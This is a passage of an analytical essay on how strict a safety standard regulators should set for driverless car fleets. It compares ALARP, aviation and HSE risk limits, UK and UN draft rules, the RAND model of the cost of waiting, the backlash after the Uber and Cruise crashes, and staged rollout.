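Between the two limits, a company must reduce the risk until it is *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP). In 1949, after a rockfall killed a miner in an unsupported tunnel, the Court of Appeal held in *Edwards v National Coal Board* that an employer may omit a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The company from the discussion of liability had 50 serious crashes a year, each causing $1 million of harm. It could reduce these to 10 with precautions that cost at most $800,000 per crash prevented, and to 5 by also cutting its cars'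 top speed, at $4 million per additional crash prevented. An ordinary comparison of costs and benefits would require it to reach only 10, as would ALARP if "grossly disproportionate" means three times the benefit. If it means ten times, a figure that British nuclear guidance has mentioned for the most serious risks, the company must also slow its cars and reach 5.

The extra strictness makes some sense when a company estimates its own costs and benefits, because it can easily exaggerate the costs and understate the benefits. But it is a poor way to spend money on safety. The lower speed would cost $20 million a year to prevent five crashes, or $4 million per crash, while the safer crossings in the earlier example prevented crashes for $200,000 each.

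The aviation target looks far stricter than any of these. If the city's cars average 25 miles an hour, they drive 40 million hours a year, so a failure that happened once in a billion hours would occur once in 25 years. But the target applies to each type of failure separately. The engineers who set it started from the record of existing airliners, which had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and attributed about a tenth of those to the aircraft's systems. They decided that new designs should do no worse than this rate of one per ten million hours. They then assumed that an airliner has about 100 systems failures that could destroy it, and allowed each a hundredth of the total, or one per billion hours.

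The one-in-a-billion limit is therefore the limit from an "at least as good" rule, divided by 100. If a driving system also had 100 ways to fail catastrophically, and each failure killed one person, these failures could kill four people a year across the fleet.

| Principle | What sets the limit | Deaths allowed a year in the example city |
|---|---|---|
| GAMAB | The existing system | 12 |
| Positive risk balance | Human drivers | Fewer than 12 |
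| British upper limit | A fixed risk per person | 10 |
| Aviation target, all 100 failure types | The record of earlier aircraft | 4 |
| Minimum endogenous mortality | The death rate of older children | 1 |
| British lower limit | A fixed risk per person | 0.1 |
| Aviation target, one failure type | A hundredth of the aviation total | 0.04 |
| ALARP | The cost of the next precaution | No fixed number |

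The strictest figure in the table is 300 times lower than the most lenient, and only the first two principles compare the fleet with human drivers. "Safe enough by engineering standards" could therefore mean almost anything from the same risk as human drivers to a risk more than 99 percent lower.

A strict target can also be much weaker in practice. Nobody can test for one failure in a billion hours, because a single aircraft would have to fly for about 114,000 years. Engineers instead calculate the figure from the reliability of the parts. If they overlook a cause that makes several parts fail together, the true rate can be many times higher. For software, the guidance calls for a more rigorous development process when a failure would do more harm, but it gives no failure rate.

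Some of the calculations rely on assumptions about how people will react. Boeing's analysis of a flight-control function on its 737 MAX assumed that pilots would respond to a false activation within about four seconds. After false activations in 2018 and 2019, pilots did not regain control, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

Some of the principles are even stricter about disasters. The HSE suggests that it is intolerable for a single industrial site to have more than a 1 in 5,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 50 people. At that rate, such accidents would kill an average of 0.01 people a year, a thousandth of the 10 deaths that the HSE's upper limit allows in the example city. Harm can grow faster than the number of victims, for example when hospitals fill up, but this hardly explains a factor of 1,000.

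### Added risks and replaced risks

The strict limits on products make more sense when a product's failures add to human errors instead of replacing them. Suppose brake failures caused 200 serious crashes a year in the example city, the same number that drivers cause. The total would double. A brake doesn't take over the driver's job, so we can't use the driver's error rate to decide how often a brake may fail. The same is true of an airliner's systems, whose failures add to pilots' mistakes.

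A driving system's crashes happen instead of a human driver's, so the strictness of past product regulation is weak evidence for a strict limit on driverless cars. Minimum endogenous mortality is explicitly a rule about adding a new danger to people's lives. Applying it to a driverless fleet ignores the crashes that human drivers already cause. GAMAB and the positive risk balance are rules about replacing an existing system, so they are the relevant ones for a fleet that only replaces human drivers.

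In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to nearby residents' risk of dying in an accident. At current American rates, about 60 people in a city of 100,000 die in accidents each year, so the same rule would allow 0.06 more deaths a year. The goal is strict because it treats the reactor as an extra danger, even when the reactor replaces a coal plant whose smoke also kills people. It covers both operators' mistakes and faulty equipment, so it doesn't hold machines to a stricter standard than people.

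Real fleets would replace both human driving and bus trips. Suppose 900 million of a fleet's billion miles replace human driving, and the other 100 million carry people who would otherwise have taken the bus. Human drivers would have had 180 serious crashes over those 900 million miles, and the buses would have had two carrying the other passengers. The fleet therefore does no more harm than the travel it replaces if it has at most 182 serious crashes. Human drivers would have had 200 over the full billion miles, so there is a sound case for requiring the fleet to have 9 percent fewer crashes than they would. A city could estimate this margin from bus ticket sales.

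Another reason for leniency towards people doesn't apply to products. A city lets mediocre drivers keep their licences partly because losing one can put someone out of work. A software release has no livelihood, so the city can withdraw it on weaker evidence. But passengers who can't drive, such as blind people, may depend on a driverless fleet as much as a driver depends on a licence, and a hasty withdrawal would harm them.

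### The argument from capacity

Perhaps we hold machines to stricter standards because their designers have more opportunity to prevent errors. A driver who comes round a bend and finds a child in the road has about a second to react. If he panics and swerves into a cyclist, a court will ask what a reasonable person would have done in that emergency. The engineers who decide how a car responds to the same scene have time to simulate it thousands of times and consult colleagues. They can also remove a fault when they learn of it, whereas nobody can remove a driver's tiredness. On this view, we excuse human errors because of human limits, which don't excuse the designer of a machine.

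The principle behind this is reasonable. The law already expects more from a surgeon than from a passer-by giving first aid. The principle also counters the consistency argument, because it implies that the amount of harm is not all that matters. If two people each cause one injury, and only one of them could have prevented it by pressing a button, we don't treat the two injuries alike.

However, the argument supports ALARP, not any particular margin below the human baseline. If the company can get down to 10 crashes at a reasonable cost, its limit should be 10, and if the best available technology would still have 150, its limit should be 150. The argument is strongest for faults that the company already knows about, such as its cars driving past school buses in Austin, because the designers' advantage is greatest there. A city could reasonably require a fix or a withdrawal within a fixed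 number of days, without changing the fleet's overall limit.

A driver has to deal only with the scene in front of him, while an engineer has to prepare in advance for every scene that thousands of cars will meet. *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) lists nearly 30 reasons why an automated car might have to stop, from flash ice to passengers who interfere with the driving, including combinations of events that are "beyond imagination". Engineers also don't write a neural network's responses one by one. Having time to work on a problem is an advantage, but it doesn't make a fault easy to find or fix. Waymo tested a software update for closed freeway lanes in simulation, but its cars still entered closed lanes after the update.

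Human limits don't excuse the officials who license drivers and design roads, because they have years to reduce the risk, while a driver has one second to react. Officials could require devices that stop a drunk person from starting a car or that keep every car to the speed limit. British road policy already works partly on this basis. It aims to design roads and vehicles so that people's inevitable mistakes don't kill anyone, and the government wants to cut deaths and serious injuries by 65 percent from their 2022 to 2024 level by 2035. A similar reduction in the example city would leave 70 serious crashes a year. A council applies the argument to only one side if it holds the fleet to what is practicable but accepts whatever its human drivers do.

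The most serious objection to judging a machine by what it could achieve is that people may face a greater risk without it. Suppose a fleet of self-driving cars has 100 serious crashes a year and could have 50 at a modest cost, but the company won't pay. If regulators refuse to license the fleet, the city will have the human drivers' 200 crashes instead, and more people will be injured every year that regulators wait for a better fleet.

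But this doesn't excuse the company. A surgeon who saves a patient's life but carelessly leaves a clamp inside her has left her better off than if he had never operated, and she still has a complaint. So do the victims of the 50 avoidable crashes. The city should decide whether to license the fleet by comparing it with human drivers, but what the company owes people depends on which crashes it could have avoided. The city should therefore license the fleet and make the company pay for avoidable crashes. Threatening to withdraw the licence would be less effective, because the company knows that withdrawing it would raise the number of crashes from 100 to 200.

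### What regulators have chosen

Regulators of driverless cars have mostly avoided setting a numerical standard. Britain's draft safety principles, in the Department for Transport's consultation of June 17, 2026, set the standard at the level of careful and competent human drivers. The Automated Vehicles Act would have allowed a higher standard, but the department gives three reasons for not choosing one. First, nobody has defined a measurable standard above careful and competent. Second, when respondents to an earlier consultation described driving above that level, they mostly listed things careful and competent drivers already do. Third, a standard stricter than the international one would probably delay the cars and their safety benefits.

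British traffic law also requires human drivers to be "careful and competent", and a driver who falls below that standard commits an offence. On paper, Britain therefore treats people and machines alike, but in practice the police catch few careless drivers, while a company has to satisfy the government before its cars may drive themselves. It is still partly open which drivers should serve as the benchmark, though the draft says that any comparison should use unimpaired, undistracted people who follow the rules.

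The department also rejected a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. Britain has too few driverless cars to show whether they meet such a target, and some police collision records are unreliable. Crash statistics are available only after the cars are on the road, too late to inform the decision to authorize them. These are good reasons not to judge the first cars by their crash rate, but they will weaken as the cars drive more miles.

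The draft has ten principles about behavior instead of a number. Cars should obey traffic laws, behave predictably, interact safely with emergency services and drive themselves only within the limits they were designed for. The agency that runs Britain's driving tests has helped adapt its examiners' framework for machines. According to *Automated vehicles*, the Dutch vehicle authority plans to compare automated lane-keeping systems with people good enough to train as driving examiners. The British department reasons that if each car behaves as careful and competent drivers do, the cars together will be as safe as those drivers. But good behavior in a test is weaker evidence about a machine than about a person.

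The draft also protects particular groups less than the text that introduces it. The department says that better road safety overall should not come at the expense of any group of road users, but the draft's sixth principle rules out only a "disproportionate" increase in a group's risk. The example fleet that raised pedestrian crashes from 60 to 90 while cutting the total to 180 would clearly break the first rule, but its owner could dispute whether it broke the second. The British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) expects the final version to go to Parliament next year.

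The United Nations body that harmonizes vehicle rules adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems on June 24, 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The draft that the British department quotes requires the cars to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Companies must make a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the vehicle is safe enough, and the rules set no single performance figure, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The evidence must come from simulation, test tracks and real roads, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), and companies must keep monitoring and reporting after the cars are in use.

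Britain began requiring safety cases for North Sea oil platforms after a fire on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. They suit a machine whose worst failures are too rare to measure, because a company can point to backup systems and engineering tests as well as miles driven. But the company writes the argument, and an assessor can easily mistake a long document for a sound one. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. The official inquiry found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe and treated the work as paperwork. The FIA, which represents motoring organizations, welcomed the UN rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* but described them as a beginning, not a "definitive validation".

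The United States, by contrast, wants tests with clear pass marks. Kröger and Brettin contrast Europe, where a company needs approval before it sells a vehicle, with the American practice of voluntary self-assessment. Federal law requires vehicle standards to be objective, and Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, said a manufacturer should be able to "know with certainty" whether its vehicle meets them (Claims Journal, *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*, 2026). On July 30, 2026, NHTSA announced a three-year, $5 million consortium to speed up work on the first such standards, and allowed Zoox to put up to 2,500 robotaxis a year into commercial service for two years (NHTSA, *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*).

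A month earlier, NHTSA had withdrawn its proposed AV STEP program for overseeing driverless cars, according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). In September the Department of Transportation again promised competency standards in a national strategy. Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026) lists a proposal on lamps and a workshop on driverless cars among the autumn's regulatory steps, but no performance standard, so the cars are spreading before there is a test for them.

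Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, propose combining a pass mark with a crash rate. An independent tester would first put the car through set situations, much like a human driving test, and then estimate its crash rate in simulated traffic. Since crashes are rare, the simulator makes dangerous events more common, and the tester corrects for this afterwards. Suppose another car cuts in dangerously once every 10,000 miles, and the driverless car crashes in one of every 1,000 such cases, or once in ten million miles. If the simulator makes these events 1,000 times as common, the car crashes about once every 10,000 miles, and the tester divides the measured rate by 1,000.

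Testing in simulated traffic could make the required distance achievable before any car goes on sale, but the estimated crash rate is accurate only if the simulated drivers behave like real ones. If real drivers cut in twice as often as the simulated ones, the true crash rate from this cause is twice the estimate.

Liu and colleagues also cite a study finding that over 90 percent of driverless cars' crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behavior beforehand, and conclude that testers should not concentrate on rare situations. The figure doesn't quite show that, because the remaining crashes could have happened in a much smaller share of the miles, which would make rare situations more dangerous per mile.

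Kröger and Brettin examined rules on self-driving cars, including those of the EU, Germany, Switzerland and the United States. Under these rules, a car that can no longer cope must bring itself to a stop, in what regulators call a *minimal risk condition*. Kröger and Brettin point out that the stopping place need not be safe, so a taxi standing in the fast lane of an expressway in Wuhan might have satisfied such a rule. The rules also barely cover how the car should then get back into traffic or off the road.

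## What a stricter standard costs

Britain's transport department chose not to hold driverless cars to a stricter standard than careful and competent human drivers, partly because doing so would probably delay the cars. Delaying safer cars also leads to injuries. If the example city refuses a fleet that is 10 percent safer than its human drivers, it will have 200 serious crashes next year instead of 180. Nobody can tell which 20 of the 200 the fleet would have prevented, so none of the victims can blame the council. If the council licenses the fleet, everyone it injures will know that a driverless car hit them. Officials who want to avoid blame therefore have a reason to refuse the fleet, even though more people will get hurt.

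The harm from refusing a machine depends on how safe it is and what it would replace. A fleet with Waymo's measured crash rate would have about 10 serious crashes a year, so keeping it out would mean 190 more. But a new fleet only 10 percent safer than human drivers would make the city more dangerous if it took its passengers from a fleet like Waymo's.

A strict limit can also prevent more crashes than it causes if it makes a company improve. Suppose a licensed fleet would stay at 180 crashes a year, but the company could get down to 100 within three years if the city withheld the license until then. Waiting would cause 60 extra crashes over the three years, but the better fleet would then prevent 80 a year and make up for those within nine months. The city could do better still by licensing the fleet at once and making the company pay for its crashes, provided that paying is enough to make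 the company improve.

### A 2017 model of the cost of waiting

Nidhi Kalra, who co-wrote the 275-million-mile calculation, and her RAND colleague David Groves made the best-known estimate of this cost for a whole country. Their 2017 report, *The Enemy of Good*, compares letting Americans buy driverless cars once these are 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer. The model takes a set of assumptions about how much people drive, how fast they adopt the cars and how fast the cars improve, and estimates the deaths each year. Kalra and Groves ran it for 500 sets of assumptions. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of them:

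| | Release at 10 percent safer | Wait until nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Cars are nearly perfect by | 2035 | 2040 |
| Cars do 80 percent of American driving by | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Waiting leads to 520,000 more deaths in this comparison. Over the long term, waiting did not save more lives under any of the assumptions. It came close to matching early release only if the cars improved quickly without many people using them, which *The Enemy of Good* treats as implausible. Over the short term, early release saved more lives in "nearly all conditions", according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives*.

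These numbers are not forecasts. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, stress that the model doesn't predict how fast people will adopt the cars or the cars will improve, because the user supplies both. Kalra's spouse, who had worked on Google's driverless car project (later Waymo), ran a company that was developing driverless vehicles. RAND disclosed this and said neither he nor the companies had influenced the report.

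In the table, early release makes the cars nearly perfect only five years sooner, but it gives people 20 more years to start replacing their old ones. The result depends heavily on people buying a car that is only slightly safer than a human driver, and on no crash interrupting sales. Joyce Pressley, an injury researcher at Columbia University, told NBC News (*There May Be One Million Reasons Self-Driving Cars Make Sense*) that the projected savings seemed high because the nation's cars take decades to replace. Slower replacement would reduce the savings under either policy, but it is also a reason to start early.

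### What has happened since

The record since 2017 counts against the model's assumption about learning. Waymo's 271 million driverless miles are less than one ten-thousandth of the 3.3 trillion miles Americans drove in 2024, yet its own figures show a 95 percent reduction in serious crashes. Waymo has therefore come close to "nearly perfect" without widespread use, at least on city streets. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that its cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. Practice on public roads still seems to help, since an analysis in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per mile was falling as its fleet grew. Waymo's success doesn't show that other companies could match it with so few miles.

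Adoption has been much slower than the technology seemed to allow. The model assumed that people would buy the cars. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, a paper by Scanlon, Kusano and other Waymo employees, reports that driverless systems operate mainly in commercial fleets such as taxis and trucks. Someone who would never buy a car that is 10 percent safer may still hail one, but a company has to pay for every vehicle. Waymo estimated that at a little over 4 million miles a week it was preventing one serious-injury crash about every eight days. Those miles are about 0.006 percent of American driving.

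A strict error standard probably isn't why self-driving cars have saved so few lives. Arizona's governor was enthusiastic about the cars and wanted fewer regulations, but they spread slowly even there. Waymo had hoped to open in London by September 2026, but it still lacked permits, and Auto Express' *Waymo takes autonomous taxis off US motorways* reports that the service is not expected until 2027. A stricter standard reduces the number of lives saved only when a company would otherwise have put the cars on the road.

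### The case for waiting

Kalra accepted that early release might backfire. She told RAND that a backlash against a crash by "even a relatively safe autonomous vehicle" could halt the industry and lead to more deaths than anything else. She thought the best policy was probably somewhere between releasing cars barely safer than human drivers and waiting for nearly perfect ones.

Suppose the example city can license a fleet that is 10 percent safer than human drivers now, or wait three years for one that is 50 percent safer. Waiting would mean 60 more crashes, because the first fleet would prevent 20 a year. Licensing now carries a probability q of a backlash that keeps the fleet off the road for five years, starting just when it would have become 50 percent safer and begun to prevent 100 crashes a year. The backlash would mean 500 more crashes, for an expected loss of 500q, so waiting is better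 if q is more than 60/500, or 0.12.

In general, if W is the number of years of waiting, L is the length of the backlash in years, and a and b are the crashes that the early and the better fleet would prevent each year, waiting pays when:

q > (W × a) / (L × b)

The answer is sensitive to the details:

| Change to the example | Waiting pays if q is above |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.12 |
| The backlash starts as soon as the city releases the fleet | 0.23 |
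| Without cars on the road, the company needs five years to improve, not three | 0.52 |
| The backlash lasts one year | 0.60 |
| The backlash also stops fleets in nine similar cities | 0.012 |

In the last row, the first city to license a fleet has a reason to take extra care, since a disaster there could stop fleets elsewhere. But if all ten cities wait, they together have 600 crashes that the fleets would have prevented, and the threshold returns to 0.12.

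The calculation also assumes that the fleet takes over all driving on its first day, and that waiting removes the risk of a backlash. The second assumption makes waiting look better than it is. A fleet that is 50 percent safer than human drivers would still kill about six people a year in the example city, and any of those deaths might cause an outcry. To be the better choice, waiting has to lower the probability of a backlash by more than 0.12.

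### After the Uber and Cruise crashes

An Uber test car that was driving itself killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 while its safety driver watched a television show on her phone, according to the Washington Examiner's *Uber resumes testing driverless cars, months after fatal crash*. Uber stopped testing in all four of its test cities, and Toyota and the start-up nuTonomy paused their own tests, Marketing Mag's *Uber suspends autonomous vehicle testing after self-driving car kills pedestrian* reported. Eight days after the crash, Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing in the state, an unusual step for him, according to Korosec (2018) in *Uber’s Self-Driving Vehicle Tests Have Been Suspended by Arizona’s Governor*. In May, Uber closed its Arizona program for good, according to Bloomberg's *Uber Plans to Resume Testing Self-Driving Cars in Pittsburgh After Deadly Crash*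 (2018).

Uber resumed driving in Pittsburgh nine months after the crash, with a smaller and more cautious program. General Motors and Ford continued with their plans in the meantime. A federal bill on driverless cars failed in the Senate that year, but the crash may not have been the cause, since trial lawyers and several Democrats had their own objections to the bill. Uber sold its self-driving business in 2020. That year, Waymo opened its driverless service to the public around Phoenix, of which Tempe is a suburb, and it has since driven more miles there than anywhere else.

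The second crash happened in San Francisco on October 2, 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, which General Motors controlled. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying in part that the company had misrepresented the safety of its cars. Cruise halted its driverless cars across the country, its chief executive resigned, and the company later admitted filing a false report with federal regulators. General Motors stopped funding the taxis in December 2024.

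Cruise never recovered, but Waymo kept driving in the same city. Waymo had driven about 7 million driverless miles by the end of that October, so it has driven about 97 percent of its total since the crash.

In both cases, the lasting damage fell mostly on one company. Suppose the example city had two companies, each doing half the driving, and a backlash took one of them off the road for nine months. This would result in about 38 crashes that could have been avoided, compared with 60 if the city waited three years. Waiting would therefore be worse even if the backlash were certain.

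Two crashes are a small sample, and each seriously injured or killed only one person. A day with hundreds of crashes could plausibly cause a much longer and wider ban. The Wuhan outage stopped new licences for the whole Chinese industry for about three months, even though no injuries were reported. But if the council fears a disaster with hundreds of crashes, spending three years lowering the average crash rate may not make one any less likely. Cruise's history also suggests that the size of a backlash depends partly on the company's honesty, which a lower crash rate can't replace.

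### Whether to give way to other people's bias

If the council sets a stricter limit because it thinks the public would overreact to a crash by a machine, is it being rational or passing on the public's bias?

Holding machines to a stricter standard can be rational. If a crash would lead to a ban, and people would die because of the ban, the council has to plan for that as it would for bad weather, whether or not it agrees with the people who would demand the ban. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* makes a similar point in reply to the objection that any delay leads to deaths. It argues that if the aim is safety, the cars have to behave acceptably to earn the public's trust.

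There are reasons to be wary of this argument, however. American courts don't let airlines refuse to hire men as cabin crew just because passengers prefer women, since that would let passengers' prejudice decide who gets a job. A machine has no claim to fair treatment, but the people whom human drivers injure during the delay have a claim to be protected. A stricter limit may also confirm the fear that led to it, because residents will reasonably infer that the council knows of some danger. And a council that gives way whenever people threaten to overreact gives taxi drivers or rival companies a reason to stir up fear.

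The council should therefore look for less harmful ways to prevent the overreaction before it accepts more crashes. It could publish the human crash figures next to the fleet's every month, investigate every serious crash in public, and ban conspicuous errors such as passing school buses. Such a ban would address what frightens people more directly than a lower crash total would. If residents would be just as frightened by 100 crashes as by 180, lowering the limit to 100 won't make a backlash less likely.

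People's reluctance to ride is an even weaker reason for a strict limit. If only about a tenth of residents would ride in a fleet that is 10 percent safer, licensing it might prevent two crashes a year instead of 20. Refusing a license would then do less harm, but residents who don't trust the cars can stay out of them.

### Small fleets first

The council could allow machines to do some of the city's driving. Scanlon and colleagues write that successful safety technologies usually start with a limited release, after which researchers measure how well they work and more people adopt them. They give the example of airbags. Early designs were dangerous to some occupants, and airbags had killed 320 Americans by the start of 2009. Manufacturers improved them, and NHTSA estimates that frontal airbags saved 50,457 lives between 1975 and 2017. A rule that no airbag may ever kill anyone would have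 caused far more deaths than it prevented.

Suppose the fleet is allowed to do 5 percent of the city's driving in the first year, 20 percent in the second, 50 percent in the third, and all of it after that. If the fleet is half as dangerous as human drivers, it prevents 75 serious crashes in the first three years. Releasing it everywhere at once would prevent 300, and waiting three years would prevent none.

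The city can recover much of the difference by moving faster when the evidence is good. In the first year the fleet drives 50 million miles, over which human drivers would have 10 serious crashes and a fleet like Waymo's would probably have one at most. Such a fleet would easily pass the test for that distance, which allows four crashes, and the city could skip the remaining stages.

A fleet that is only 10 percent safer than human drivers would need to drive about 2.8 billion miles to prove it, which would take 56 years at the first year's pace. If a council demands this proof before each expansion, the fleet will stay small for decades, and 19 of the 20 crashes a year that it could prevent by expanding will still happen. A council should instead let the fleet expand if it is probably no worse than human drivers, taking its engineering into account.

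If the fleet is 50 percent more dangerous than human drivers, it will have about 75 crashes over 250 million miles, where human drivers would have had 50. That difference is usually large enough to detect. The city needs roughly the same number of miles to detect it at any pace, so staging doesn't reduce the 25 extra crashes. But a fleet that did all the driving would cover the 250 million miles in three months, perhaps before anyone had compiled the crash reports, and by then the city might have nothing to replace it with. With stages, the city would find out at the end of the second year, while people still did most of the driving.

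Staging is most valuable against correlated failures. By the earlier formula, 1,000 taxis that stall together do 11,000 units of harm, while 50 do only 75, which is less than one-hundredth of the harm from one-twentieth of the cars. A fault that would cause 500 serious crashes across the full fleet would cause about 25 in the first year. To keep this protection as the fleet grows, the city needs the limit on how many cars share a software release.

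The early stages shouldn't rely on a person in the driver's seat, however. MITRE (2021), a non-profit research organization, warns that people make poor safety drivers and that a system with a human backup might be more dangerous than a fully automated one. The Uber crash is a good example. It is safer to limit the number of cars, their speed and where they drive.

Early fleets also produce few crashes, so companies will want to report substitutes such as hard braking or near misses. TRL, a British transport research company, recommends collecting such data from the start, but notes that nobody has yet established how closely these measures track risk. The city can check this as crashes accumulate, and shouldn't let a company expand based on near-miss data alone.

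The city also needs conditions for withdrawing the cars. California's freeway ban is a partial withdrawal that leaves city streets open. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that Waymo said it would keep testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. According to CBS News, the state will review the ban once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to roadworks and emergency vehicles. This limits the harm the ban can do. At the rate Waymo estimated, stopping its whole service for a month would lead to about four more serious crashes. Nobody can calculate the effect of the freeway ban in the same way, because Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways.

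A city could publish such conditions before it licenses a fleet. For example, if cars enter closed lanes again after the company has reported a fix, they could lose access to freeways until an independent tester has tried them on unfamiliar roadworks. Publishing the conditions would also constrain the council, which might otherwise respond to one dreadful video with a five-year ban. If advance conditions shortened a backlash from five years to one, the probability needed to justify waiting would rise from 0.12 to 0.60.

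### Adding up the margins

A cautious council may accept several arguments for a stricter standard and add up the margins. Suppose it collects these from the earlier examples:

| Worry | Margin on its own | What remains after a better remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A 10 percent yearly chance of 500 crashes in one day | 25% | 10 crashes a year, if one fault can cause at most 100 |
| Roadworks and emergencies that the cars can't avoid | 22% | Nothing, if the limit covers all crashes |
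| Victims who get no compensation | 20% | Nothing, if the company pays |
| Nobody to blame | 10% | 10%, after payment and explanation |
| Ambulances delayed by taxis | 10% | Harm equal to 20 crashes a year |

Adding the margins together gives 87 percent, which would limit the fleet to 26 serious crashes a year, but this counts the 22 percent margin twice. That margin applied only to ordinary driving. The council expected 60 crashes in unavoidable conditions and allowed 140 elsewhere, so the total of 200 already reflects it. The 20 percent margin was for a fleet that never compensates anyone, and the council can require compensation instead.

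The remaining worries should be added together. On the earlier guesses, a crash with nobody to blame is an eighth worse than one with somebody to blame. That applies to all of the fleet's crashes but only 20 of the human drivers' 200, so the human total counts as 202.5. The possible disaster adds 10 crashes a year to the fleet's total, and the ambulance delays do as much harm as 20 more. The fleet then does no more harm than human drivers if it has at most about 150 ordinary crashes a year, which is a margin of about 25 percent. If the council insisted on a limit of 26 crashes, it would reject a fleet with 100 ordinary crashes, whose total harm counts as about 144, and accept about 59 crashes' worth of extra harm every year. Waymo's fleet would meet either limit.

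A shared fault, a hacker and a storm unlike any in the training data could also each cause the same disaster, such as 500 crashes in a day. The council should count its 10 percent estimate once if it covers such a day from any cause, but add the chances together if it thinks each cause has its own 10 percent chance. It may count both the victims of the disaster and the people injured during a ban that follows, because they are different people.

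Some of these margins should also shrink over time. The margin required by a short record shrinks as the taxis drive more miles, and ambulance delays are easy to count, but ordinary driving provides almost no evidence about the chance of a disaster. The council should therefore record the reason for each part of its limit and the evidence that would change it. If a year of dispatch records shows that the taxis delay ambulances only a quarter as much as the city feared, the limit should rise from about 150 to about 165.
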